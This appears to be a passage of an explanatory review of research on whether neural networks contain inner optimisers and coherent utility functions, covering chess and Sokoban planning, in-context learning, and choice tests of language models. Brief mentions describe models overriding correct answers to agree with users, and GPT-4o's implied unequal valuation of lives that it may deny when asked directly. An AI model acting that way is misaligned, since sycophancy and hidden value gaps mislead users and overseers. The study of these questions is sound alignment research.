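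### When the network finds the move but doesn't play it

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adds a more serious qualification. It examines which move the same network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network would have played the winning move if it had stopped at an earlier layer, but its final output was a different move. These failures weren't rare, since a nearly identical selection process had yielded 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Nearly half of the failed puzzles ended in checkmate.

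The look-ahead seemed to be working in these positions. The earlier experiments gave similar results on them, and a probe could still identify the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. But most of the winning moves began a sacrifice, and the final layers usually replaced them with quieter moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity in a late layer so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved, so the original weight on threats did help in some positions.

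The network has a second output, which estimates the result of the game from a given position. The researchers used it to compare the position after the winning move with the position after the move the network had chosen. The winning move scored higher in 97 per cent of the failed puzzles, so the network's choices went against its own scores, as they did for the agent that walked through the wall in the coin game. The comparison is a little unfair, because the network gets these scores only if someone runs it again on each resulting position. The full engine does this, and with enough search it finds the winning moves the network missed.

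The training objective doesn't explain the failures either. Sandmann and colleagues tested these puzzles with the search that generates Leela's training targets, and it gave the winning move 93.1 per cent of the weight on average. They suggest that the network learned a preference for safety that suits most positions and also applied it to unusual ones. This resembles the shard theorists' picture, since look-ahead would be one of several influences on the network's decision.

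### Plans in Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Researchers have studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planner or model of how the game works. It has three layers, which run three times before each move, and a memory that lasts from one move to the next.

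In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions mapped the routes the agent was going to take.

To test whether the agent used this map, they built levels that it could solve by a short route or a long one. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They then edited its internal state to mark the short route as one it would never use and the start of the long route as its next step. The table compares the results of editing the last layer with those of same-sized edits in random directions.

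| Level | Agent took the long route after the edit | Agent took the long route after a random edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two routes for the agent | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Two routes for a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans also got better when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the agent plans a direct route, then replaces it with a longer one when the direct route turns out to be blocked.

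Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had looked for signs that a network of the same design evaluates plans. They distinguish having a plan from searching, which means generating several plans, predicting their results and picking the one with the highest value. They could read box movements from the network up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy, but they couldn't find a value attached to each plan. Extra thinking time also didn't help in proportion to the number of positions that a standard search program had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense.

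The researchers found that the agent sometimes walks in circles before making a push it can't undo. Its plan changes 60 per cent faster while it circles, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1 points. Training had evidently taught it to accept this penalty in exchange for more time to plan.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism. The network contains grids of numbers, which they call path channels, each linked mainly to one direction of movement. A high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed in that direction. When the researchers erased what 59 of these channels had stored from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent.

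The network starts partial routes at the boxes and the targets and extends them one square at a time until they meet. If a partial route runs into a wall, negative numbers travel back along it and erase it, which leaves room for another route. When two routes lead a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

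So this network does consider alternatives, and the strength of a route works somewhat like a score. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a real inner optimiser that acts in an environment. They also report that the scores don't match the reward. Every step reduces the reward, so a longer route should score lower, but a route's length doesn't affect its strength. The network still usually chooses short routes because their pieces meet sooner. The researchers used this to get the agent to take the longer of two routes.

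The agent appears to prefer short routes, but the strengths that decide between routes don't represent this preference. The network meets the 2019 definition only if we count competition between pieces of route as a search and the strengths of those pieces as an objective. It doesn't clearly represent two finished levels and rank them.

### Optimising a prediction

A different kind of inner optimisation may occur in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers can learn to run an optimisation algorithm on the examples in their input. Suppose the input contains pairs of numbers (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), followed by a new *x* whose *y* the network has to predict. One method is to fit a line *y* = *wx* by gradient descent on half the squared error. Starting from *w* = 0, a single step gives *w* = ηΣ*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ, so the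 prediction is

ηΣ*y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ*x*)

In its simplest form, an attention layer, the main component of a transformer, can compute this kind of sum. It compares the new item with each earlier one and adds up the earlier values, weighted by the comparison. One layer can therefore carry out one step of gradient descent, and each further layer can carry out another. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.1 and a new *x* of 3, the predictions after the first three steps are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching the correct answer of 6.

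Showing that a trained network really does this is harder, because other algorithms lead to the same predictions. Jenner and colleagues point out that many studies of such learning examine behaviour rather than mechanism, and often use simple tasks and specially trained models.

Even if the claim is right, the network searches over values of *w* and scores them by how well they fit examples already in the input. It doesn't compare actions by their consequences. Predicting house prices this way wouldn't lead a network to push prices up or make them easier to predict. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise say that this sort of optimisation doesn't amount to agentic behaviour. The network would be an optimiser under the 2019 definition if the fit counts as an objective it represents, but this search wouldn't give it preferences about the world.

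### Search in written reasoning

The argument about the amount of computation assumes that a network can do only a fixed amount for each answer. Reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer, can do more because each new token takes another pass through the network, with everything written so far as input. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that being able to store intermediate results would favour inner optimisers, because it gives a system more time to finish its computations.

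A model's written working can contain a readable search. For example, the model may try one approach to a proof, reach a contradiction, and go back to try another. Bush and colleagues mention such self-correction in DeepSeek-R1, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning. Sandmann and colleagues describe reasoning models as searching through possible chains of thought, after which training makes the successful chains more likely.

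*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that gradient descent can teach a transformer to carry out depth-first search in writing, provided the training data contains suitably chosen examples of written reasoning. Depth-first search follows one path until it reaches a dead end, then backs up to try another. In the researchers' construction, a network with *k* layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(*k* − 3) steps, which is three steps with four layers and nine with six, so deeper networks need to back up less.

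Some planning also happens inside the network. *ParaScopes* (2025) counts studies of internal circuits, including one of how a language model plans ahead when writing poems, among the strongest evidence for this. But when most of the search is in the text, it may be better to think of the optimiser as the whole running process rather than the network's weights (its parameters). The network uses its weights to generate options and evaluate progress, while the text contains the goal and the attempts so far. Leela's engine similarly divides the work between the network and the search program.

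A model can use the same weights to search for a proof of a theorem after one prompt and for a counterexample after another. Each search has an objective, which comes largely from the prompt. The weights might still bias the model towards some aims in every conversation, for example by making it more likely to suggest certain approaches or to abandon others too soon. We couldn't detect such a bias from one search, however clearly the model wrote it out.

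The final answer may not follow from the search either. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which the middle layers of a language model contained the right answer, but the later layers overrode it because the prompt included false examples or because the model tended to agree with the user.

### From a search to a utility function

Hubinger and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume a network that searches will have a coherent objective. They consider this reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one. Under Wentworth's definition, search might not be sufficient, because a general search takes its objective as an input, as a taxi driver takes a destination from each passenger.

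The cleaning robot with one shard for rubbish and another for tools might use a single route planner for both. Researchers could find the planner, read its routes and steer the robot by editing them, as they did in Sokoban. They would still not know how many tools the robot would give up for a piece of rubbish, or whether this differed between the kitchen and the workshop.

Evidence from the game-playing networks can't settle this, because each network was trained on only one game. Sokoban also involves no chance, so a planner for it never has to weigh outcomes by their probabilities. Leela's second output estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing, which is close to an expected utility, but the move the network chooses isn't always the one those estimates favour.

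Better evidence would come from finding one internal score that determines choices in several contexts. For example, researchers could raise the value that the cleaning robot's network assigns to a tool. If the robot then became more willing to leave rubbish for tools, by the same amount in kitchens as in workshops and in proportion to the odds of success, that would be good evidence of a utility function. The chess and Sokoban experiments changed moves and routes within a single game, so they couldn't test for such a score.

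## What choice tests on language models show

Researchers can also look for a utility function without examining a network's internals, by asking a language model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checking whether one set of utilities fits its answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming Google's chief technology officer, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". A model might not act on the preferences it states in these answers.

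The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so a program chose which pairs to ask about. It favoured outcomes it had compared least often and pairs of outcomes whose utilities seemed close.

### Fitting utilities to noisy answers

A language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each question ten times, showed the options in both orders, and fitted a Thurstonian model, a method that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced in 1927. The method treats the utility of an outcome *x* as a random quantity with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). In each comparison, the chooser draws a utility for both outcomes and takes the higher one. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

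*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose a horse has a mean utility of 1 and a kayak has a mean of 0. If both variances are 0.5, the chooser takes the horse with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent. If both variances are 8, this falls to Φ(0.25), or 60 per cent.

The researchers fitted the utilities to some of each model's choices and used them to predict the rest. They also trained simple probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. Both methods worked better for larger models.

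### Cycles and scale

Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, became rarer as models improved on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, the probability that a group of three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1 per cent. Choosing at random would make it 25 per cent, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

Larger models were also more decisive, which the researchers interpret as a form of completeness. But an agent that is indifferent between two options also satisfies the completeness axiom, and its answers might waver in the same way as those of an agent with a preferential gap.

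Cycles can also become rarer without any change in a model's values. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The answers form a cycle about 22 per cent of the time if the random part of each comparison has a standard deviation of 4, but only about 0.05 per cent of the time if the standard deviation is 0.5. A larger model might therefore have fewer cycles just because it interprets the descriptions more accurately. Many of the comparisons are also easy, since almost any sensible ranking puts a kayak above an asteroid impact.

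### From a ranking to expected utility

A chooser whose preferences contain no cycles may only rank its options. If it prefers a car to $3,000 and $3,000 to nothing, the utilities 2, 1 and 0 fit these preferences, but so do 100, 1 and 0. Under the first set, the chooser should be indifferent between $3,000 and an even chance of the car or nothing. Under the second, it should strongly prefer the gamble. We can learn which set is right, or whether any set is, only from choices between lotteries.

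Even a consistent ranking of lotteries isn't enough to show that a system maximises expected utility. Someone who makes the usual Allais choices could rank the four options A, B, D, C from best to worst. That ranking has no cycles, so a test of transitivity would not detect the violation of independence.

Mazeika and colleagues therefore tested lotteries separately. They estimated a lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. Suppose a model's choices imply a utility of −1 for $0 and 1 for $100. An even chance of either should have a utility of 0, so if the model's choices imply −0.4, the error is 0.4. The average error shrank as models got larger.

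The error also tended to be smaller in models with higher MMLU scores when the researchers left the models to work out the probabilities, with a correlation of about −0.68. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should equal the average of its utilities for the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances.

This is better evidence for expected utility than the scarcity of cycles, because the Thurstonian method gets the distances between utilities from how reliably the model chooses one outcome over another, and these distances need not match the model's attitude to gambles. But a small average error doesn't rule out violations in particular cases, such as the Allais choices.

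*Utility Engineering* also describes 20 small scenarios in which a starting situation leads to a good or bad ending with some probability. In larger models, the utility of a starting situation more closely matched the value of the endings it was likely to lead to. The match was much worse when the researchers calculated that value with unrealistic probabilities, such as ones that made a promotion less likely after hard work.

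Finally, the researchers asked questions without listing any options, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did so 36.6 per cent of the time. Some of the other answers may have nearly tied with the top option, but a precise maximiser would have scored much higher.

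### When the order of the options decides the answer

Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it chose whichever was labelled option A. When they raised the money to $10,000, it chose the money in either position, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in either position. They conclude that GPT-4o picks A when it is indifferent but has to choose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same with B.

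They correct for this by averaging over the two orders, which turns "always pick A" into a 50 per cent chance of each outcome. The fitted utilities predicted new choices considerably better after averaging. However, averaging can make choices look consistent when they are inconsistent in each order, or inconsistent when they are consistent in each order. The table gives two invented examples. The first presentation lists X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, and the second reverses each pair.

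| Model | Choice | First presentation | Reversed | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ava | X over Y | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| | Y over Z | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| | X over Z | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Ben | X over Y | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| | Y over Z | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| | X over Z | 60% | 10% | 35% |

Ava usually picks whichever option comes first. In the first presentation, it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Swapping the order of the options in each pair reverses this cycle, but averaging the two presentations gives a perfectly consistent ranking of X, Y, Z. Ben ranks the outcomes X, Y, Z in one presentation and Z, X, Y in the other. Its preferences are consistent within each presentation, but their averages form a cycle.

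Ava's average ranking reflects a real but slight preference for X over Y and Y over Z. But a trader who always listed his own offer first could usually get Ava to swap through all three options and back to the one it started with, charging a fee for each swap. Whether we should call Ava consistent depends on whether we want to find its underlying preference or predict how it will answer a given question.

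Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found a similar effect in real models. They gave five models pairs of short stories and asked which act was worse. Each story described a breach of one of seven moral principles. They took six sets of stories, at different levels of severity, from an existing collection and showed each pair in both orders, so each model gave 12 sets of answers. They read the probability of each answer directly from the network, so they didn't need to average over repeated samples.

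In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the principles. Only eight of those sets had a probability of at least 90 per cent for the preferred answer in every pair. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, for example, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst kind of wrong, but second from last when the options were reversed.

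When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to have a consistent ranking, and those four rankings were almost identical. None of these average rankings appeared in any individual set. An evaluator who saw only the averages would have concluded that the models shared a stable moral hierarchy.

Still, the separate sets are far from random. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and if a coin toss decided each pair, only about one set in 416 would fit a ranking, compared with the three in five that did. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking, six of them decisively. A change of ranking between severity levels may also be reasonable, because the stories are different, but a change caused only by the order of the options is harder to defend.

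### One ranking with noise, or several rankings?

Wasson's results don't show whether the inconsistencies are noise around one ranking, as a Thurstonian model assumes. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models compared 50 items on each of four tasks. They judged which joke was funnier, which person to sacrifice to a runaway car, which US city had more people, and which radioactive isotope had the longer half-life.

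If a chooser has one ranking and every item is equally noisy, its choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if it picks X over Y 70 per cent of the time and Y over Z 80 per cent of the time, it should pick X over Z at least 80 per cent of the time. The researchers measured how far each model fell short of this on average, and compared the result with simulated choices from a single noisy ranking. They repeated the comparison separately for each wording of the question and each order of the options, so averaging over wordings and orders couldn't have caused the shortfall.

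On all four tasks, all seven models departed from a single ranking by more than noise could explain. The excess ranged from about 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. A single ranking could therefore approximate a model's choices very well in some cases and poorly in others.

The test is also limited because *Utility Engineering* lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 15.5, 0.5 and 0.5. By the Thurstonian formula, the chooser picks X over Y 60 per cent of the time, Y over Z 84 per cent and X over Z only 69 per cent. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the mean utilities give a single ranking. So the violations are evidence against equal noise, but they don't by themselves refute the model that Mazeika and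 colleagues used.

A cycle in a model's more frequent choices is harder to attribute to noise. In one example from Chawla and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No set of mean utilities fits all three choices, whatever the variances.

The researchers propose that a model contains several rankings and uses a different one each time it answers. Each ranking can be consistent even if the combined answers are circular, as with the company board whose majority votes formed a cycle. They fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, with some random choice added, and used it to predict the model's choices on pairs they had held back. The mixture usually predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and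 the half-lives.

The number of rankings a model seemed to need depended on the task. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes. Its smaller predecessor, Gemma 3 12B, needed about two for the dilemmas and one for the jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about five for the dilemmas and three for the city populations. Two of its city rankings put Denver third, almost level with New York, but the most common one put it 41st. A city's population is a matter of fact, so several rankings may reflect confusion about facts as well as conflicting values.

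The moral rankings in Wasson and colleagues fit this proposal less well. Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture of rankings could produce a model's exact probabilities, and one could in only 13 of the 60 sets. Ben's answers in the first presentation show how a model can fail this test. If 90 per cent of the rankings in a mixture put X above Y and 90 per cent put Y above Z, at least 80 per cent must do both and so put X above Z, but Ben chooses X over Z only 60 per cent of the time.

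The two findings are compatible, because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without reproducing them exactly. Here too, averaging makes a model look better, because it pulls probabilities towards 50 per cent, and a chooser that tossed a coin for every pair would easily pass the mixture test.

### Testing axioms one at a time

A single consistency score can hide which requirements a model meets. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measured several requirements separately in 12 models. The models had to choose an investment immediately, without reasoning in writing. Each option listed an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk.

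Every model preferred an option with a higher return and lower risk. Every model also passed a continuity test. As one of two investments gradually improved, each model went from preferring the other, to being indifferent, to preferring the improved one. The table gives other results for five of the models, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Model | Transitivity | Treats identical options equally | Keeps the same odds when a worse option appears |
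| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

Qwen's score of 0.001 means that when both options were the same investment, it gave one label about 99.95 per cent of the probability. Buchanan and Foster removed this bias from the transitivity scores by comparing the two orders. If Δ*u* is the advantage that the network gives to label A over label B, and Δ*u*′ is A's advantage after the investments change places, the corrected difference is

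½(Δ*u* − Δ*u*′)

The correction cancels any bonus for label A, because the bonus appears in both terms, but it keeps a real difference between the investments, because that difference changes sign. This has the same effect as averaging over orders in *Utility Engineering*, so the high transitivity scores apply to the models' underlying leanings, as they would for Ava.

The last column covers the effect of adding a third investment that is worse than both of the others. Adding it shouldn't affect the choice between the original two, a requirement economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. This is different from the independence axiom that the Allais choices violate. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds, but the added investment mostly changed how strongly the models preferred one option, and seldom changed which one they preferred.

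Buchanan and Foster then estimated each model's attitude to risk. They assumed that an investment's value is

*V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a positive β means the model dislikes risk. All 12 models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. These differences can matter. Given an expected return of 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, or 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 30, a model with a β of 0.003 takes the riskier investment and a model with a β of 0.011 takes the safer one.

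The formula is a form of expected utility, and it fitted the open-weight models' choices closely. But the researchers assumed this formula and didn't test it against others. A model that subtracted a fixed multiple of σ from the return would also seem averse to risk, and that rule can violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

### Models that reason before answering

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on all four axioms of expected utility theory, including the theory's own version of independence. Across several model families and sizes, models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned in writing before answering.

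The researchers studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. When it chose between a certain sum and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's expected payment exceeded the certain sum. It gave probabilities nearly their actual weight and showed little of people's usual tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Larger Qwen 3 models had been averse to risk in the investment test, where they couldn't reason first. The tasks and model sizes differ, but the contrast suggests that the utility function we infer may depend on whether the model can calculate before it chooses.

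Qwen3-4B departed from expected value in one respect, strongly preferring a gamble with known even odds to one with unknown odds. That choice alone could reflect a belief that the unknown odds were worse than even. The model would violate expected utility theory if it also preferred the known odds when the winning and losing outcomes were swapped.

Tak and colleagues also told the model to imagine being afraid or angry. It almost never gambled under the fear prompt, whatever the payment, but the anger prompt made it gamble more, even when the gamble paid less on average than the certain sum. The prompt could therefore change the model's attitude to risk while the stakes and probabilities stayed the same. A defender of convergence could say that the model was following its instructions, in which case the instructions supplied part of the utility function.

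### Consistency across kinds of question

Most of these tests ask a model to choose between two options. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) instead compared two ways of asking for a number. They described a person's tastes to six models, then asked how much that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another.

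If a model says that a person would pay $400 for one of two equally priced flights and $300 for the other, it should also say that the second would need to be $100 cheaper to be equally attractive. The models' answers to these two kinds of question still disagreed when the questions were repeated, and no single set of dollar values fitted them.

Ford and colleagues tested the models' judgements about another person's preferences. An agent with consistent preferences of its own could still be bad at estimating someone else's, so these results are weak evidence about what the models themselves prefer, but they are a reason to ask about a model's own preferences in more than one way. *Utility Engineering* has a possible example of answers that depend on how the question is asked. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it may deny valuing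 one country's people above another's if someone asks it directly.

### Imitation or selection for goals?

The arguments from exploitation and from training on many tasks both predict consistency because inconsistent agents achieve less. Language models could also be consistent because they learned to predict text in which people's preferences mostly make sense. Most people would rather receive $10,000 than $10, and their writing reflects this.

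*Utility Engineering* tested 23 chat models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, but no reasoning models. Training rewarded them for predicting text, following instructions and giving answers that people liked, but not directly for ranking options such as kayaks, horses and tax policies consistently. Their consistency is therefore evidence that gradient descent can produce a fairly stable ranking as a by-product, but only weak evidence that pursuing goals caused it.

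Other results in *Utility Engineering* suggest that the models imitate their training data. Different models' utilities became more alike as the models improved, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute mainly to the overlap in their pretraining data. Larger models also came closer to discounting future money hyperbolically, as people do, which means that a month's delay matters more if it starts now than if it starts in a year. For example, an agent that divides a payment's value by 1 plus the number of months until it arrives will take $100 now over $150 in a month, because 150/2 is only 75. Asked about the same two payments a year earlier, it would choose the $150, because 150/14 is more than 100/13.

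An agent like this changes its mind as the date approaches, so no fixed utility function over amounts and dates fits its choices at both times. On this measure, larger models looked more like people and less like the consistent maximiser of the theory. (The researchers left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent discount curve.)

The same network can also express very different utilities. The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician and asked it to choose between outcomes. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those as Donald Trump. An ordinary chat model's utilities may likewise belong to the assistant character it has learned to play. A single utility function might still predict the model's behaviour if it played that character everywhere, but a prompt could make it play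 a different one.

A model can rank outcomes consistently without having goals about them. Gemma 4 31B used a single ranking to compare city populations, but this doesn't suggest that it wants cities to be large. It may similarly have learned which outcomes people consider better, and report this when asked for a preference. An internal representation of utility, such as the one the probes found, could reflect either the model's own goals or its knowledge of people's judgments.

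Direct training can change these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the choices of a simulated assembly of citizens, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Buchanan and Foster gave the same model two different attitudes to risk by training it on the probabilities that each attitude implied, and its later choices closely matched the targets. In both experiments, the researchers trained the model to express preferences they had chosen, so neither experiment shows what preferences a model would develop if it were trained for some other purpose.

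To separate imitation from selection, researchers would need to give a model the same test after pretraining and after each later stage. If imitation were enough, larger models should have more consistent preferences after pretraining alone. If selection for achieving goals mattered, consistency should rise during reinforcement learning, even on choices that the rewards never covered. Researchers can't tell which is right from the trend with scale in *Utility Engineering*, because every chat model had been through both kinds of training. The test would also have to allow for models that may not reliably answer "A" or "B" straight after pretraining, which could make their preferences look less consistent than they are.

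## Whether more capable models act more consistently

A language model's answers to choice tests may predict little beyond its answers to other choice tests. If one utility function predicted the model's behaviour outside these tests too, the model should, for example, work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models do this.

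### Working for a preferred outcome

They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, using the method from *Utility Engineering*. The four types of outcome were policy proposals and numbers of lives saved among followers of different religions, people of different countries, and animals of different species. The 28 rankings, one for each model and type of outcome, predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting, and the least accurate predicted 88.9 per cent.

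The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did two versions of every task, one promising an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and the other promising one from the bottom third. Three language models judged which of the two pieces was better without seeing the promises.

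To check that quality could change at all, the researchers also varied the prompts in other ways.

| Comparison | How often the first version won, ignoring ties |
| --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The plea for effort clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. The high-ranked outcome made no clear difference in any combination. A small effect is still possible, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for its win rate runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent.

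An agent that dislikes effort should work harder for an outcome it values more, while one that doesn't mind effort should do its best for any outcome it wants, whether or not anyone pleads with it to try harder. The models fit neither description. They may have doubted that the sponsor existed, or training may have taught them to do the same job whoever benefits, as a professional translator would. Even so, utilities that predict a model's choices very accurately didn't predict how well it worked.

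A promised outcome can still affect a model's work. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, models wrote worse entries for harmful causes that developers had probably trained them to oppose, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. They also describe an earlier study in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on their performance. So some preferences may affect what a model is willing to do but not how hard it tries.

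### The hot mess hypothesis

Some researchers doubt that greater intelligence makes behaviour more consistent. The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that it usually makes behaviour less coherent, an idea he called the hot mess theory.

He tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Some of them made a list of 60 entities: animals and other organisms, well-known people, institutions and machine learning models. Five people ranked the list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence. He asked the second group, among other things, how well one could explain an entity's behaviour as trying to optimise "a single fixed utility function". Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, the more intelligent entities tended to rank as less coherent.

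The people who ranked coherence disagreed widely, and Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot. He also suggests that intelligent creatures may look less coherent only because people understand fewer of their actions. A crow, for example, might be as coherent as a sea anemone but have plans that are harder to follow.

A less coherent agent could also be more effective if it is more capable. Sohl-Dickstein treats an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By this measure, an agent with 1,000 units of capability that applies a fifth of them coherently is more effective than one with 100 units that applies half.

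### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Three years later, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions about coherence with measurements of models' mistakes. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The squared bias is the error of the model's average answer, and the variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error, with both summed over all the questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

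On coding tasks, a model scores 1 on a test if its program passes and 0 if it fails, so the target is always 1. Suppose a model passes a test with probability *p*. Its average score is *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The squared bias and variance add up to 1 − *p*, so the variance's share of the error is *p*. The table compares two invented models on one test.

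| Model | Passes the test | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| Later | 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

The later model makes a quarter as many errors as the earlier one, and its results vary by the same amount. Its error-incoherence is four times as high only because its bias has fallen.

But error-incoherence doesn't always rise with skill. A model that always passes eight tests out of ten and always fails the other two also has an average error of 0.20, but none of that error is variance.

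### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed software bugs and answered questions about safety, such as whether they had a survival instinct. For most tasks, the researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

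Variance made up more of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since harder questions usually need more reasoning, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, separating those of above-median length from the rest. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence, although both groups were about equally accurate. Unlike the difference in the table, this one therefore didn't come from a change in accuracy.

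*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions could explain this result. A short plausible argument may support only one or two of the available answers, while a long one could support any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more with any model, so the result might reveal little about the models.

Error-incoherence rose when models rambled. Giving them a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced it on the science questions for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more opportunity to backtrack after mistakes.

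Averaging several answers also helped, because it divides the variance by the number of answers without changing the bias. If the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, averaging four answers lowers the variance to 0.04 and its share of the error from 80 to 50 per cent. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first before making a second.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Variance's share of the error fell with model size on easy questions, but stayed about the same or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

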